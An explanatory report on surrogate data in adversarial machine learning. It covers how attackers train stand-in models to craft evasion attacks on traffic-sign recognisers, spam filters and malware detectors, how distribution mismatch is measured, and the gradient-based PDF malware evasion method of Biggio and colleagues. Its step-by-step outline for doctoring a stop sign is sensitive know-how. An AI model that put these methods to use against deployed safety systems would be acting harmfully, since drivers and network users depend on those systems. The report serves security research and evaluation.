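# Surrogate data in attacks on machine-learning classifiers

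## What is surrogate data, and how does it differ from training and test data?

In machine-learning security, surrogate data is data that an attacker collects to use in place of a classifier's training data. Suppose a company trains a traffic-sign recogniser on photographs of German signs, tests it on other photographs of German signs, and installs it in a car. An attacker wants to alter a stop sign so that the recogniser labels it a speed limit sign. The attacker has no copy of the company's photographs and cannot look inside the software, but does have several thousand photographs of Belgian signs, which are the surrogate data. The attacker can train another recogniser on these, work out which changes to a sign fool it, and hope that the same changes fool the one in the car.

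(Statisticians who study time series use the same two words for something unrelated: artificial series that reproduce chosen properties of a measured one, which they use to test for non-linear structure.)

### The German photographs

The German photographs make up the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer* how they made it. They drove around Germany in March, October and November 2010, recorded about ten hours of daytime video, and cut out every sign the car passed. This gave 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then removed every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, and took 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes.

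A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set, its label space. Here the input is a small colour picture of one sign and the label space is the 43 German sign types.

A distribution describes how likely each input, and each pairing of input and label, is in a given source of data. In German daytime traffic, for example, pictures of a yield sign under a grey sky are more common than pictures of one half hidden behind a lorry. The distribution is usually written p(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. Nobody can write this function down for photographs of signs, so the learning algorithm uses a data set, which is a finite number of draws from the distribution.

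The distribution also depends on how people gather and filter the data. Cars pass stop signs slowly, so the raw video for GTSRB contained far more frames of a stop sign than of a sign on a fast road. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images per sign, partly to keep signs in slow traffic from being overrepresented. Another team could film the same roads, skip that step, and get a different distribution.

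Training data is the set of labelled examples from which the learning algorithm fits the model's parameters. *DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacking sign recognisers, counts 39,209 training images in GTSRB. Test data is a separate set of labelled examples that developers use after training to measure accuracy. GTSRB has 12,630 test images, a quarter of the whole. Stallkamp and colleagues split the images at random but preserved the share of each class and kept all 30 images of each physical sign in the same set. Otherwise, near-identical images of one sign would have appeared in both sets, and a recogniser could have scored well on the test by memorising them. Test data is therefore designed to have the same distribution as the training data but no samples in common with it.

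Deployment inputs are whatever reaches the classifier once it is in use. They come without labels and may not follow the training distribution. For example, the GTSRB video was all recorded in daytime, but a classifier used in a car may also receive images taken at night. An attacker's doctored sign is also a deployment input.

| | Who gathers it | Samples in common with the training set | Distribution |
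|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developers | All | The one the model fits |
| Test data | The developers | None | The same, by design |
| Deployment inputs | The product in use | Normally none | Close at best, and liable to drift |
| Surrogate data | The attacker | Usually none | Anything from the same to very different |

### What the Belgian photographs share with them

The Belgian and German sets share an input type (a picture of a single traffic sign) and a task (naming the sign), but almost everything else about them may differ.

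Surrogate data for a traffic-sign classifier comes from different roads, cameras and years than the training and test data, and its classes differ too. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the national data sets that researchers use most, and an attacker can obtain several of them as easily as the developers can.

| Data set | Country | Sign classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
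| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,839 |
| BelgiumTS | Belgium | 62 | 7,125 |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 |
| TT100K | China | 127 | 30,000 |
| RTSD | Russia | 106 | 105,509 |

There are 62 Belgian classes and 43 German ones, so some Belgian signs have no correct German label, and the attacker has to decide which Belgian class corresponds to which German one. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) compares two closely related designs, but the researchers still had to synthesise or replace missing German classes. An attacker could also use a global dataset instead of a national one. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes 82,724 signs with class labels, in 313 classes, from streets around the world.

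The appearance of road signs varies more with distance. A German warning sign is a white triangle with a red border. Poland and Sweden use the same red border with an amber background, China uses a yellow background with a black border, and most of the Americas use a yellow diamond. Warning signs in a Belgian surrogate set therefore have about the same shape and colour as German ones, unlike those in a set from the United States.

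Even if an attacker's surrogate data matches the mix of signs on German roads, its class frequencies may differ from those of the training data, because developers often rebalance their data before training. *DARTS*, for example, expanded the 39,209 GTSRB training images to 86,000, exactly 2,000 per class, by tilting and flipping pictures. An outsider can't discover this rebalancing by observing road signs.

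Finally, the exact samples differ. This would be so even if the attacker drove the same roads with the same camera in the same months and applied the same filters. Such data would match the training distribution and still contain none of the training photographs. "Same distribution" and "same data" are separate conditions, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from running them together. (Several statistical tests put a number on the gap between two distributions, though they need samples from both sides, and the attacker has only one.)

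### What "raw" leaves out

If an attacker's surrogate data is raw, the attacker has only the data as collected, such as photographs, without labels or extracted features.

Labelling data takes work. Stallkamp and colleagues annotated their video with special software, and the attacker must do something similar, buy a labelled set, or show the photographs to the target and record its answers as labels. With the last method, the attacker needs only the pictures, which is why *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), a paper on copying models, describes a surrogate data set as either public or easier to obtain than the original.

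Features are the numbers that the learning algorithm works on. For a modern image network they are the pixels, so an attacker doesn't need to discover them. Older recognisers used features computed from the pixels. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts GTSRB, provides the photographs along with several ready-made feature sets, including histograms of edge directions (1,568 or 2,916 numbers per image) and a 256-number histogram of hues. Changing a sign's colour would affect a classifier that used the hue histogram far more than one that used only edges.

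The gap is wider in malware detection because a program file has no obvious equivalent of pixels. Some detectors use features of the file's code (static analysis), and others use features of its behaviour when it runs (dynamic analysis). Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the first decade of this research, that padding a file with instructions that never execute does nothing against a dynamic detector. An attacker could not tell from raw malware samples which kind of detector the target uses.

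### The vocabulary of the attack

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained classifier, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data. The altered input is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes it, usually in a way people would overlook, until the classifier gets it wrong. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, writes the change as δ and adds it to the input x. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the classifier's output f(x + δ) differ from the true label while some measure of δ's size stays within a budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign.

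An attacker can find a good δ more efficiently by knowing how the classifier's output responds to small changes in each pixel. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate this. In a black-box setting, the model's internals are hidden, and the attacker has roughly two options. One is to send inputs, called queries, to the target and adjust the picture according to the outputs. The other is to train or download a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and whose parameters the attacker can inspect. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate model sometimes also work on the target, which is called transfer. Surrogate data matters mostly because attackers use it to train the surrogate model.

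"Black-box" covers a wide range of access to the target. *SoK* and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) both separate attackers who can query the target from those who send it nothing until the final doctored input. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from the firm neurocat and Volkswagen, distinguishes four grades, in which the attacker gets class probabilities, only the final label, a limited number of answers, or no answers. The last is the hardest position for an attacker, and a natural one for someone trying to get malware past a scanner on a stranger's computer. Such an attacker depends entirely on surrogate data or on a model that someone else has trained. The current reference for all these terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

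### Where the definitions disagree

The main disagreement is over whether surrogate data has to come from the same distribution as the training data.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attack detectors of malicious PDF files. They assume that the target classifier f trains on a data set D drawn from p(X, Y), and that the attacker, who has neither f nor D, collects a surrogate data set D′ from the same distribution. They suggest that the attacker could intercept network traffic while the classifier is running, or gather legitimate and spam emails from another source. The second method fits their assumption badly because a bank and a university, for example, receive different spam, so a training set from one is not a sample from the other's distribution.

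The assumption is still useful because it gives the attacker the best surrogate data short of the original. If a defender measures the damage under this assumption, an attacker with worse data is unlikely to do more. But the defender does not learn how much damage an ordinary attacker could do.

Biggio and Roli loosen the requirement. Their attacker collects surrogate data from a similar source, and a shared distribution is the ideal rather than a condition. They also give a compact way to write down what an attacker knows, as a tuple of four components:

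(D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the parameters that come out of training. (X here means the feature set, not the random input of p(X, Y).) For the sign recogniser these are the German photographs, the pixels, the type of network and training procedure, and the network's weights. A hat over a letter marks a component that the attacker knows only imperfectly and has to replace with a stand-in. The settings that matter are then:

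- (D, X, f, w), perfect knowledge. This is the white-box case, and the attacker needs no surrogate data.
- (D̂, X, f, ŵ), limited knowledge with surrogate data. The attacker knows that the target takes pixels and knows the type of network, but trains it on Belgian photographs and gets different weights.
- (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), limited knowledge with a surrogate learner. The attacker does not know the type of network either and picks one.
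- (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), zero knowledge. Even the features are a guess.

D̂, the surrogate data, appears in every line but the first. Biggio and Roli argue that this is almost unavoidable, and that even the attacker in their zero-knowledge case knows something about the data. Anyone who knows what a classifier is for knows roughly what its developers trained it on. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of those animals. They are right that an attacker can use this knowledge to get the right kind of data, but their argument doesn't establish whether that data has the same distribution as the training data.

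The surrogate's weights ŵ can differ from the target's weights w even when both models are trained on the same data. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, includes a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the target, with only the random seed changed. Attacks made on that surrogate still fell about 8 to 9 points of word error rate short of attacks made on the target. The surrogate data is therefore not to blame for every failed transfer.

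Papers name these settings differently. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) call the setting in the third line, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), "black-box", while *Wild Patterns* calls it "gray-box". Like Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote both papers, they describe the surrogate data as ideally a sample from the target's own distribution. They also allow the attacker no queries and regard this as the most realistic case.

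Assion and colleagues, who study driving systems, classify attacks both by the data the attacker knows and by the data the attacker uses. The attacker may know either "training data", meaning all or a significant part of the original set, or "surrogate data", meaning data the attacker can collect from the environment in which the target works. They call surrogate data the minimum for driving systems, because anyone can film traffic. For the data used, they add a third category, "no data", which covers attacks that run on images unrelated to the task. An attacker may know one kind of data and use another. For example, an attacker with a stolen copy of the training set might still prefer to work from fresh photographs.

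The Belgian signs are doubtful surrogate data under the first question, because the car drives in Germany, not Belgium. They fit under the second, which only requires surrogate data to be related to the distribution of the task and absent from the training set. The claim about the minimum also relies heavily on the example of driving. Roads are public, but medical scans and a company's internal network traffic are not, so an attacker targeting classifiers for those may have to settle for much less similar data.

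Suya and colleagues use a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. They grade what they call auxiliary data by how far its distribution overlaps with the target's, in inputs or in labels: not at all, partly, or completely. The Belgian photographs overlap partly. Complete overlap also includes the target's actual training set, which is not surrogate data in the sense used here. Suya and colleagues grade the quantity of data separately, by whether there is enough to train a decent model. They also grade attacks that use someone else's pretrained network by the data that network was trained on, because the attacker benefits from that data without having collected any.

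When they sorted the published attacks into this grid, they found none that assumed plenty of data with partial or no overlap. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can usually find large amounts of roughly similar data on the internet but can rarely sample from a private distribution. Their survey stops in 2023, but this reasoning does not depend on the date.

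Other papers make the distinction differently. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) defines the surrogate data set as whatever data trains the surrogate model. This set is supposed to approximate the target's distribution, and in attacks on commercial cloud services it is usually much smaller than the target's original training set. *Copycat CNN* (2018), on copying networks, separates "problem domain" images, which suit the target's task but do not overlap with its training set, from "non-problem domain" images, which are unrelated to the task. For a German sign recogniser, pictures of Belgian signs would be problem-domain data and pictures of kitchens would be non-problem-domain data.

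Recent papers use surrogate data in different ways. *TransferBreaker* treats an attacker with a different public corpus as the realistic case and matched data as a limiting case. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes an attacker with "public or matched-distribution data", but its experiment trains the main surrogate on the same partition of a public benchmark as the target. An attack success rate obtained with shared data measures something different from one obtained when the attacker had to find data elsewhere, even if both papers say "black-box" and allow no queries.

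The rest of this report uses "surrogate data" in the wide sense, to mean any data of the target's input type that an attacker collects in place of the target's training data, whatever its distribution. The narrow sense, which requires a matching distribution, would be awkward to apply because the attacker usually cannot tell whether the data qualifies. In our example, the attacker can label the Belgian photographs and train on them, but has no German training set to compare them with.

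## When does surrogate data match the original distribution, and how can a mismatch be measured?

A match is simplest to get when the target's developers trained it on public data. Anyone can download GTSRB, so an attacker who knows that a recogniser was trained on GTSRB can get the same training images, which are then no longer surrogate data. The attacker can also train on GTSRB's test images, which share the training distribution, so they are about as good as surrogate data can be.

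Both sides may also have taken their data from the same source. Two antivirus firms that subscribe to the same feed of malware samples could hold different files from the same distribution, as long as they filter the feed the same way.

In experiments, surrogate data matches the original distribution by construction when a researcher splits one data set at random, then trains the target on one part and the surrogate on the other. Some researchers train both models on the same data. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews attacks on intrusion detection systems, which flag malicious network traffic. Two of the studies it describes used identical training data for surrogate and target, and several others assumed similar distributions.

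In a real attack, the attacker usually cannot confirm a match, because a direct check needs samples from the target's training set. Knowing the name of the data set is not always enough, because developers may alter it before training. *DARTS* rebalanced GTSRB, and Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*, expanded the 4,575 training photographs of a public Belgian set to at least 124,000 before training a network on them.

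An attacker who queries a target and finds that it labels Belgian signs accurately can't conclude that it learned from them. Another of the researchers' networks, trained on German photographs, labelled 97% of the Belgian and Croatian test pictures correctly.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Let p be the distribution of the target's training data and q that of the surrogate data. A distribution over pictures x and labels y factorises in two ways, and a mismatch can arise in any of the factors:

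p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

- **Different inputs:** p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y|x) = q(y|x). The pictures differ, but any given picture would get the same label in both sets. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes fitted curves to the brightness of the photographs in each set. On a scale from 0 to 255, those curves put the median at about 86 for the German pictures and 121 for the Belgian ones. A dark stop sign and a bright one still mean "stop". This kind of mismatch is also called covariate shift.
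- **Different class frequencies:** p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x|y) = q(x|y). Stop signs look the same in both sets but make up more of one than of the other, as they might if one team filmed in towns and the other on motorways. This is label shift.
- **Different meaning for the same input:** p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). For *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, the researchers needed a German counterpart to the Austrian "cyclist crossing" sign. They used the German sign that warns of cyclists. The same triangle would therefore be "cyclists" in a German data set and "cyclist crossing" in theirs. This is concept shift.
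- **Different label spaces:** the sets of possible labels, Y_p and Y_q, are not the same, as with the 43 German and 62 Belgian classes.

A change in class frequencies also changes p(x) and p(y|x), so these categories of shift are not independent. The term "concept shift" is best kept for a change in meaning that class frequencies don't explain.

The effect of class frequencies can be calculated exactly for an ideal classifier, meaning one that knows the distribution of its training data. Take a recogniser with only two labels, "stop" and "speed limit". By Bayes' rule, its log-odds for a picture x are:

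ln [p(stop|x) / p(limit|x)] = ln [p(x|stop) / p(x|limit)] + ln [p(stop) / p(limit)]

The first term on the right depends on what the signs look like, which is the same in both data sets. The second term depends only on the frequencies. If half the pictures are stop signs, that term is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If 20% are, it is ln(0.2/0.8) = −ln 4, or about −1.39. The log-odds of every picture therefore shift by about 1.39.

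This lowers the probability of "stop" from 50% to 20% for a blurred picture that could be either sign, but only from 99.9% to about 99.6% for a clear picture.

The shift is also the same for every picture, so it does not affect how the log-odds respond when a pixel changes. An attacker with the wrong class frequencies would still change the right pixels in the right direction, but might stop too early. Suppose 20% of the surrogate data and 50% of the training data are stop signs. The surrogate switches to "speed limit" once its probability of "stop" drops below 50%, but the target switches only once the surrogate's probability drops below 20%. The attacker could allow for this by changing the picture until the surrogate's probability of "stop" is well below 50%. Real networks only approximate the ideal classifier, so these results may not hold exactly.

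An attacker loses data when label spaces differ. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TSCLIP*, merged ten national and international traffic-sign collections and kept 46 common classes. No collection contained all 46. The German one had 31 and the Belgian one 36, and the Belgian collection shrank from 7,125 images to 4,194.

The traffic rules that signs convey match more closely across countries than the class lists do. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether self-driving software obeys signs, looked for equivalents of 34 Russian signs in other countries. It reports equivalents for an average of 92% of them in countries that have signed the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a 1968 treaty that standardises sign designs. This figure overstates the overlap for a sign recogniser, because an equivalent could look quite different or combine signs and road markings.

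### Grading the overlap

Suya and colleagues classify overlap as none, partial or complete. Their scale does not separate these four kinds, because overlap in either the pictures or the labels counts. Two collections of dog photographs overlap in their pictures even if one is labelled by breed and the other by colour. Partial overlap fits a target whose developers combined some public data with their own, and no overlap fits a commercial service whose training data is secret.

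Suya and colleagues rate the quantity of data separately from its overlap. Data could count as sufficient if, for example, a model trained on it comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy. A handful of photographs taken under the right conditions would have complete overlap but insufficient quantity. For convenience, Suya and colleagues put attacks that use no data under "no overlap, insufficient."

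Combining both axes with what the attacker learns from queries gives 24 settings. Half of them had no published attack.

| Overlap | Quantity | No queries | Queries: label only | Queries: top few scores | Queries: all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient | Studied | Studied | Studied | Studied |
| None | Sufficient | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Insufficient | Studied | – | – | Studied |
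| Partial | Sufficient | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Insufficient | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
| Complete | Sufficient | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |

Eight of the twelve gaps are settings where the attacker has plenty of data, but the data doesn't perfectly match the original distribution. Examples include an attacker who has thousands of Belgian photographs and a German target, and one who uses ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday pictures, to attack a classifier of medical scans.

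Later work has started to fill these gaps, at least outside the image classifiers that the survey covered. *TransferBreaker*, the 2026 study of speech recognition, gives its attacker a different public corpus from the target's. But in intrusion detection, the review by Ennaji and colleagues suggests that researchers still usually used matched data in 2024 and early 2025. The survey would have to be repeated to find out how many of the eight image settings are still empty.

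The scale is useful for sorting papers but too coarse for comparing data sets. Photographs of Belgian and American signs would both count as partial overlap with photographs of German signs, though Belgian signs look far more like German ones.

### A feasibility score for intrusion detection

Ennaji and colleagues propose a number instead. Their Transferability Feasibility Score rates how far an attack depends on similarity between the surrogate and the target:

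TFS = α·F + β·A + γ·D

F is the number of features that both models use, divided by the number that at least one uses. A compares the models' settings, such as the number of layers. It equals 1 − d/n, where d is the distance between the two lists of settings and n is the length of the target's list as a vector. D compares the data and equals 1/(1 + W), where W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Despite the name, a high feasibility score means that the attack relies on unrealistic similarity and is less feasible in practice.

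The weights α, β and γ are supposed to come from a regression that fits the three components to observed attack success rates. Fitting three weights requires at least three surrogate–target pairs, or two if the weights have to add up to 1, as the published algorithm requires. Ennaji and colleagues report one pair, with a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as the target. They give its components (F = 1.0, A = −0.61 and D = 0.61) and its score of 0.52, but not the weights.

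Equal weights would give a score of about 0.33, so the paper must have used different ones. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a score of 0.52 is compatible with any weight on data similarity from 0 to about 0.93, so the published result doesn't show whether a data mismatch matters a great deal or not at all. One pair also cannot support the paper's claim that the score correlates highly with attack success.

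The components have problems too. The surrogate uses four features and the target six, so by the paper's own formula F should be about 0.67, not 1.0. The two extra features are rates calculated from the other four, which may be why the paper treats the sets as equal. A is negative, although the paper defines its range as 0 to 1, and it's unclear what subtracting the settings of a random forest from those of a neural network means.

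Reporting features, models and data separately is a good idea because the three components are more informative than the total, whose weights have no published justification.

### Telling the two data sets apart

The proxy A-distance is a simpler measure and looks only at the inputs. It comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies how to make a model trained on one distribution work on another. To calculate it for the German and Belgian photographs, an experimenter would:

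1. take equal numbers of pictures from both sets and label each one with its country;
2. train a classifier to predict the country;
3. measure its error e on pictures that it did not train on;
4. calculate 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum of 2.

To derive the formula, let A be the set of pictures that the classifier calls German, and let P_G(A) and P_B(A) be the shares of German and Belgian pictures in A. The classifier is wrong about the Belgian pictures in A and the German pictures outside it, so e = ½[P_B(A) + 1 − P_G(A)]. Rearranging gives P_G(A) − P_B(A) = 1 − 2e. The proxy A-distance is therefore twice the difference between the two shares, for the best set A the classifier could find.

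In the brightness curves of Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes, about 46% of the German pictures and 14% of the Belgian ones have a brightness below 80. A classifier that called every picture below 80 German and the rest Belgian would be wrong about 34% of the time, which gives a distance of roughly 0.63. A neural network could also use the backgrounds, the camera's colours and the signs themselves, so it would probably give a larger distance.

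The measured distance depends on the classifier used to separate the two sets, and a large distance may have little to do with the signs. For example, if one team saved its photographs with heavier compression, a good network could separate the sets perfectly from that difference alone. All pictures of one physical sign also have to go together into either the training or the test set, as in GTSRB.

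The measure also doesn't account for labels. If an attacker and a developer sampled the same roads but labelled the cyclist triangle differently, the distance would be 0 despite the concept shift.

Only someone with the training set can calculate the distance. A defender could do so for each public collection that an attacker might download.

### What a small distance guarantees

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* how such a distance limits a model's error on new data. For a surrogate h trained on Belgian photographs, the bound is:

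ε_G(h) ≤ ε_B(h) + ½ d(B, G) + λ

ε_B(h) and ε_G(h) are its error rates on Belgian and German photographs. To get d(B, G), take any two models of the same type as h and compare how often they disagree on Belgian pictures with how often they disagree on German ones. The largest such difference, doubled, is d. In practice researchers often use the proxy A-distance as a stand-in for it. λ is the lowest combined error on both countries that any single model of this type could achieve. It covers concept shift, because no model can be right in both countries if the same triangle has two different labels.

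The proof is for two-class problems with a shared label space, and the bound is often loose. A distance of 1.6 makes the middle term 0.8, so the bound allows an error of 80% even if the other terms are zero. For the German and Belgian photographs, brightness alone would put the middle term at about 0.31, at least for networks flexible enough to use it. A bound of 31% or more isn't much help when measured cross-country errors run from about 3% to 18%.

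Even a tight bound would not guarantee that an attack transfers from the surrogate to the target. Suppose every stop sign is a red octagon and every speed limit sign is a white disc, and one recogniser uses only colour while another uses only shape. Neither makes a mistake in Germany or Belgium, and the two countries' photographs could have identical distributions, so every term in the bound could be zero. An attacker whose surrogate uses shape would disguise the corners of a stop sign, which would not affect a target that uses colour.

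The bound covers average error on ordinary photographs, not on doctored signs. If the surrogate misclassifies 3% of German pictures and the target misclassifies 1%, the two must agree on at least 96%, but they may still disagree on almost every picture the attacker has altered. A small distance is therefore evidence that the surrogate has learned the same task as the target, but not that it has the same weaknesses.

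### Sign recognisers tested in another country

Researchers can also directly measure a model's error on photographs from another country. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes trained the same small network separately on photographs from Germany, Belgium and Croatia, then tested each version on photographs from the other two countries, using only the classes the countries had in common. The figures are averages over five training runs.

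| Training country | Training images | Accuracy at home | Accuracy in the other two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39,209 | 99.64% | 97.18% |
| Belgium | 4,575 | 99.30% | 82.39% |
| Croatia | 4,044 | 99.71% | 90.24% |

All three networks were almost equally accurate on images from their own countries, so their accuracy there didn't predict their accuracy on images from other countries. The German network had about nine times as many training images as the others, which may explain some of its lead on foreign images. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Croatian network did better on foreign images than the Belgian one despite having a smaller training set.

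The researchers also trained networks on artificial pictures, which they made by distorting clean drawings of each country's signs. A network trained on artificial Belgian signs scored about 95% in Germany and Croatia, against 82% for the one trained on real Belgian photographs. Both had learned Belgian designs, so most of the loss in accuracy probably came from the photographs' narrower range of lighting, angle and wear rather than from sign design.

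*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* provides evidence to the contrary. The researchers made synthetic images that differed only in the pictogram, with even the rain kept the same. Networks scored about 99% on the designs they had trained on, but those trained on Austrian pictograms scored 84% on German ones, and those trained on German pictograms scored 82% on Austrian ones.

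A few classes caused most of this loss. The German-trained network recognised only 1% of the Austrian signs for trucks with trailers and usually mistook them for the plain truck sign. The researchers suspect this is because the German version shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. They weighted their 24 classes equally, whereas such signs are presumably rarer in a test set filmed from a car. This may be why design matters so much more in their results than in those of Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes.

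They also tested a proposed new set of Austrian pictograms, which looks more like the German designs than the current Austrian set does. The German-trained network did worse on the proposed set, at 77%, and they have no explanation for this. An attacker therefore can't reliably choose surrogate data by eye.

Germany, Belgium, Croatia and Austria all follow the Vienna Convention, but the United States does not. US warning signs are yellow diamonds, and US speed limit signs are white rectangles with the words "SPEED LIMIT", while European ones are red-bordered discs. The US no-overtaking rule usually appears as text, while European signs show two cars. A recogniser trained on German signs could easily mistake a US warning sign for a priority-road sign, because Germany marks priority roads with a yellow diamond. In a blurred picture of such a sign, the most likely label would depend on the country.

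Neither experiment included American signs, so there is no comparable accuracy figure for that larger mismatch, but it would probably be lower than the European figures. Zhao and colleagues note that the Chinese and American no-overtaking signs differ from the rest, and that some countries write "stop" in their own language. Their tests included an American collection, but they trained on two countries at a time to cover all 46 classes, so the results don't separately measure the effect of moving from European to American signs.

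The type of model also matters. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* tested recognisers on data sets from regions that it had left out of training. CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, did well. An attacker could start from such a model instead of training one from scratch.

Another option is to pool data from several countries. Serna and Ruichek (2018), in *Classification of Traffic Signs*, argue that because signs vary so much between countries, developers should either adapt a recogniser to each country or use a larger dataset. Their dataset, *European Traffic Sings* [sic], has more than 80,000 images in 164 classes from six European countries, including Germany. An attacker who downloaded it would have German signs in the surrogate data without needing to know where the target came from.

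## How does an attacker use surrogate data without querying the target?

Car makers don't let strangers test pictures on their sign recognisers, and a spammer gets no report of which messages a company's mail filter blocked. An attacker of such a system has to prepare the altered input without any answers from the target, and only finds out whether it works by using it. Published attacks of this kind mostly follow the same five steps. For the German sign recogniser, the attacker would:

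1. download photographs of Belgian signs;
2. label them, and match the Belgian classes to German ones;
3. train a surrogate model on the labelled photographs;
4. take a picture of a stop sign and use the surrogate's parameters to compute a perturbation, meaning a small change that makes the surrogate misclassify it;
5. alter a real stop sign in the same way and wait for the car.

Between the last two steps, the attacker can test the picture on a second surrogate of a different design. This catches changes that work on only one model, but it doesn't show whether the picture will fool the target, because both models are the attacker's own.

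### Labels without the target's answers

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, consider two ways to label surrogate data for an attack on a spam filter. A spammer can open an account with a public email provider, send messages to it, and record which ones the filter stops. If the spammer can't get an account behind the filter, as with a private company, they can instead label each message by whether it really is spam. Biggio and colleagues warn that these true labels may give a poor copy of the filter unless the filter is very accurate.

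The attacker wants to predict what the target will do, including its mistakes. A surrogate that reproduced the true labels perfectly would still differ from the target on every input the target gets wrong. Suppose a mail filter passes any spam that contains an invoice number. A spammer who labels messages by hand will mark those messages as spam and train a surrogate that blocks them, so the spammer won't discover the easiest way to get spam past the filter. This matters less for traffic signs, because good recognisers correctly label more than 99% of pictures of signs from their own country.

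### The 2013 attack

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 label a file x malicious if its score g(x) is zero or more, and legitimate if the score is negative. The attacker has a malicious file x⁰ and wants a version of it with the lowest possible score.

An attacker with perfect knowledge can compute g. With limited knowledge, meaning only the features and the type of classifier, the attacker collects n_q surrogate samples, trains a surrogate with its own score ĝ, and solves

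x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the file has changed, and d_max is the most change the attacker will accept. For spam, d might be the number of altered words, which the spammer limits because a heavily altered message no longer conveys what they intended.

Biggio and colleagues push the score as far below zero as the limit allows, rather than stopping once it turns negative, because a defender could catch a file that has barely crossed the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. The extra margin also helps the attack transfer, since the surrogate's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place as the target's. Demontis and colleagues make the same choice and say it is widely accepted that high-confidence adversarial examples transfer better.

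Lowering ĝ can lead the attacker astray. A classifier's score is only reliable near the data it learned from, and a small surrogate set leaves large regions empty. If the search ends in one of these, ĝ may be very low there while g is not. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate samples:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the n surrogate samples xᵢ labelled "legitimate". The function k measures the similarity between x and xᵢ. In the experiments it is e^(−d/h), where d is the distance between them, so it equals 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as d grows. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the weight of the whole term, which is called the mimicry component. This term gives the surrogate data a second use, as a sample of what legitimate files look like.

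To minimise F, the attacker computes its gradient, which is the list of how fast F changes with each feature. The attacker then:

1. takes a small step in the direction that lowers F fastest;
2. moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went beyond d_max;
3. repeats until F stops falling.

Some features, such as word counts, are whole numbers and can't change by a fraction. For these, the attacker changes the feature that best matches the gradient's direction, provided that the change lowers F.

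The same method can enforce other limits. Demontis and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and can keep a pixel unchanged by setting both bounds to its current value. Someone attacking a sign recogniser could use this to avoid changing the sky and the pole, since they can alter only the sign.

### Handwritten digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on images of handwritten digits. They trained the target, a linear support vector machine (SVM), on 100 images to separate 3s from 7s. A linear SVM scores an input by a weighted sum of its features and places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They then altered a 3 that the SVM had classified correctly, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, or an average of about 6 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

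Without mimicry (λ = 0), the SVM soon labelled the picture a 7, though it hardly looked like one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the picture became a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7. This test involved no surrogate data because the attacker had perfect knowledge.

In their main experiment, the researchers took 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. They split the files at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, which name the objects inside a PDF. Removing an object can break the file, but anyone can add one by appending a new version to the file, so the researchers let the attacker only raise the counts, by up to 50 keywords in total.

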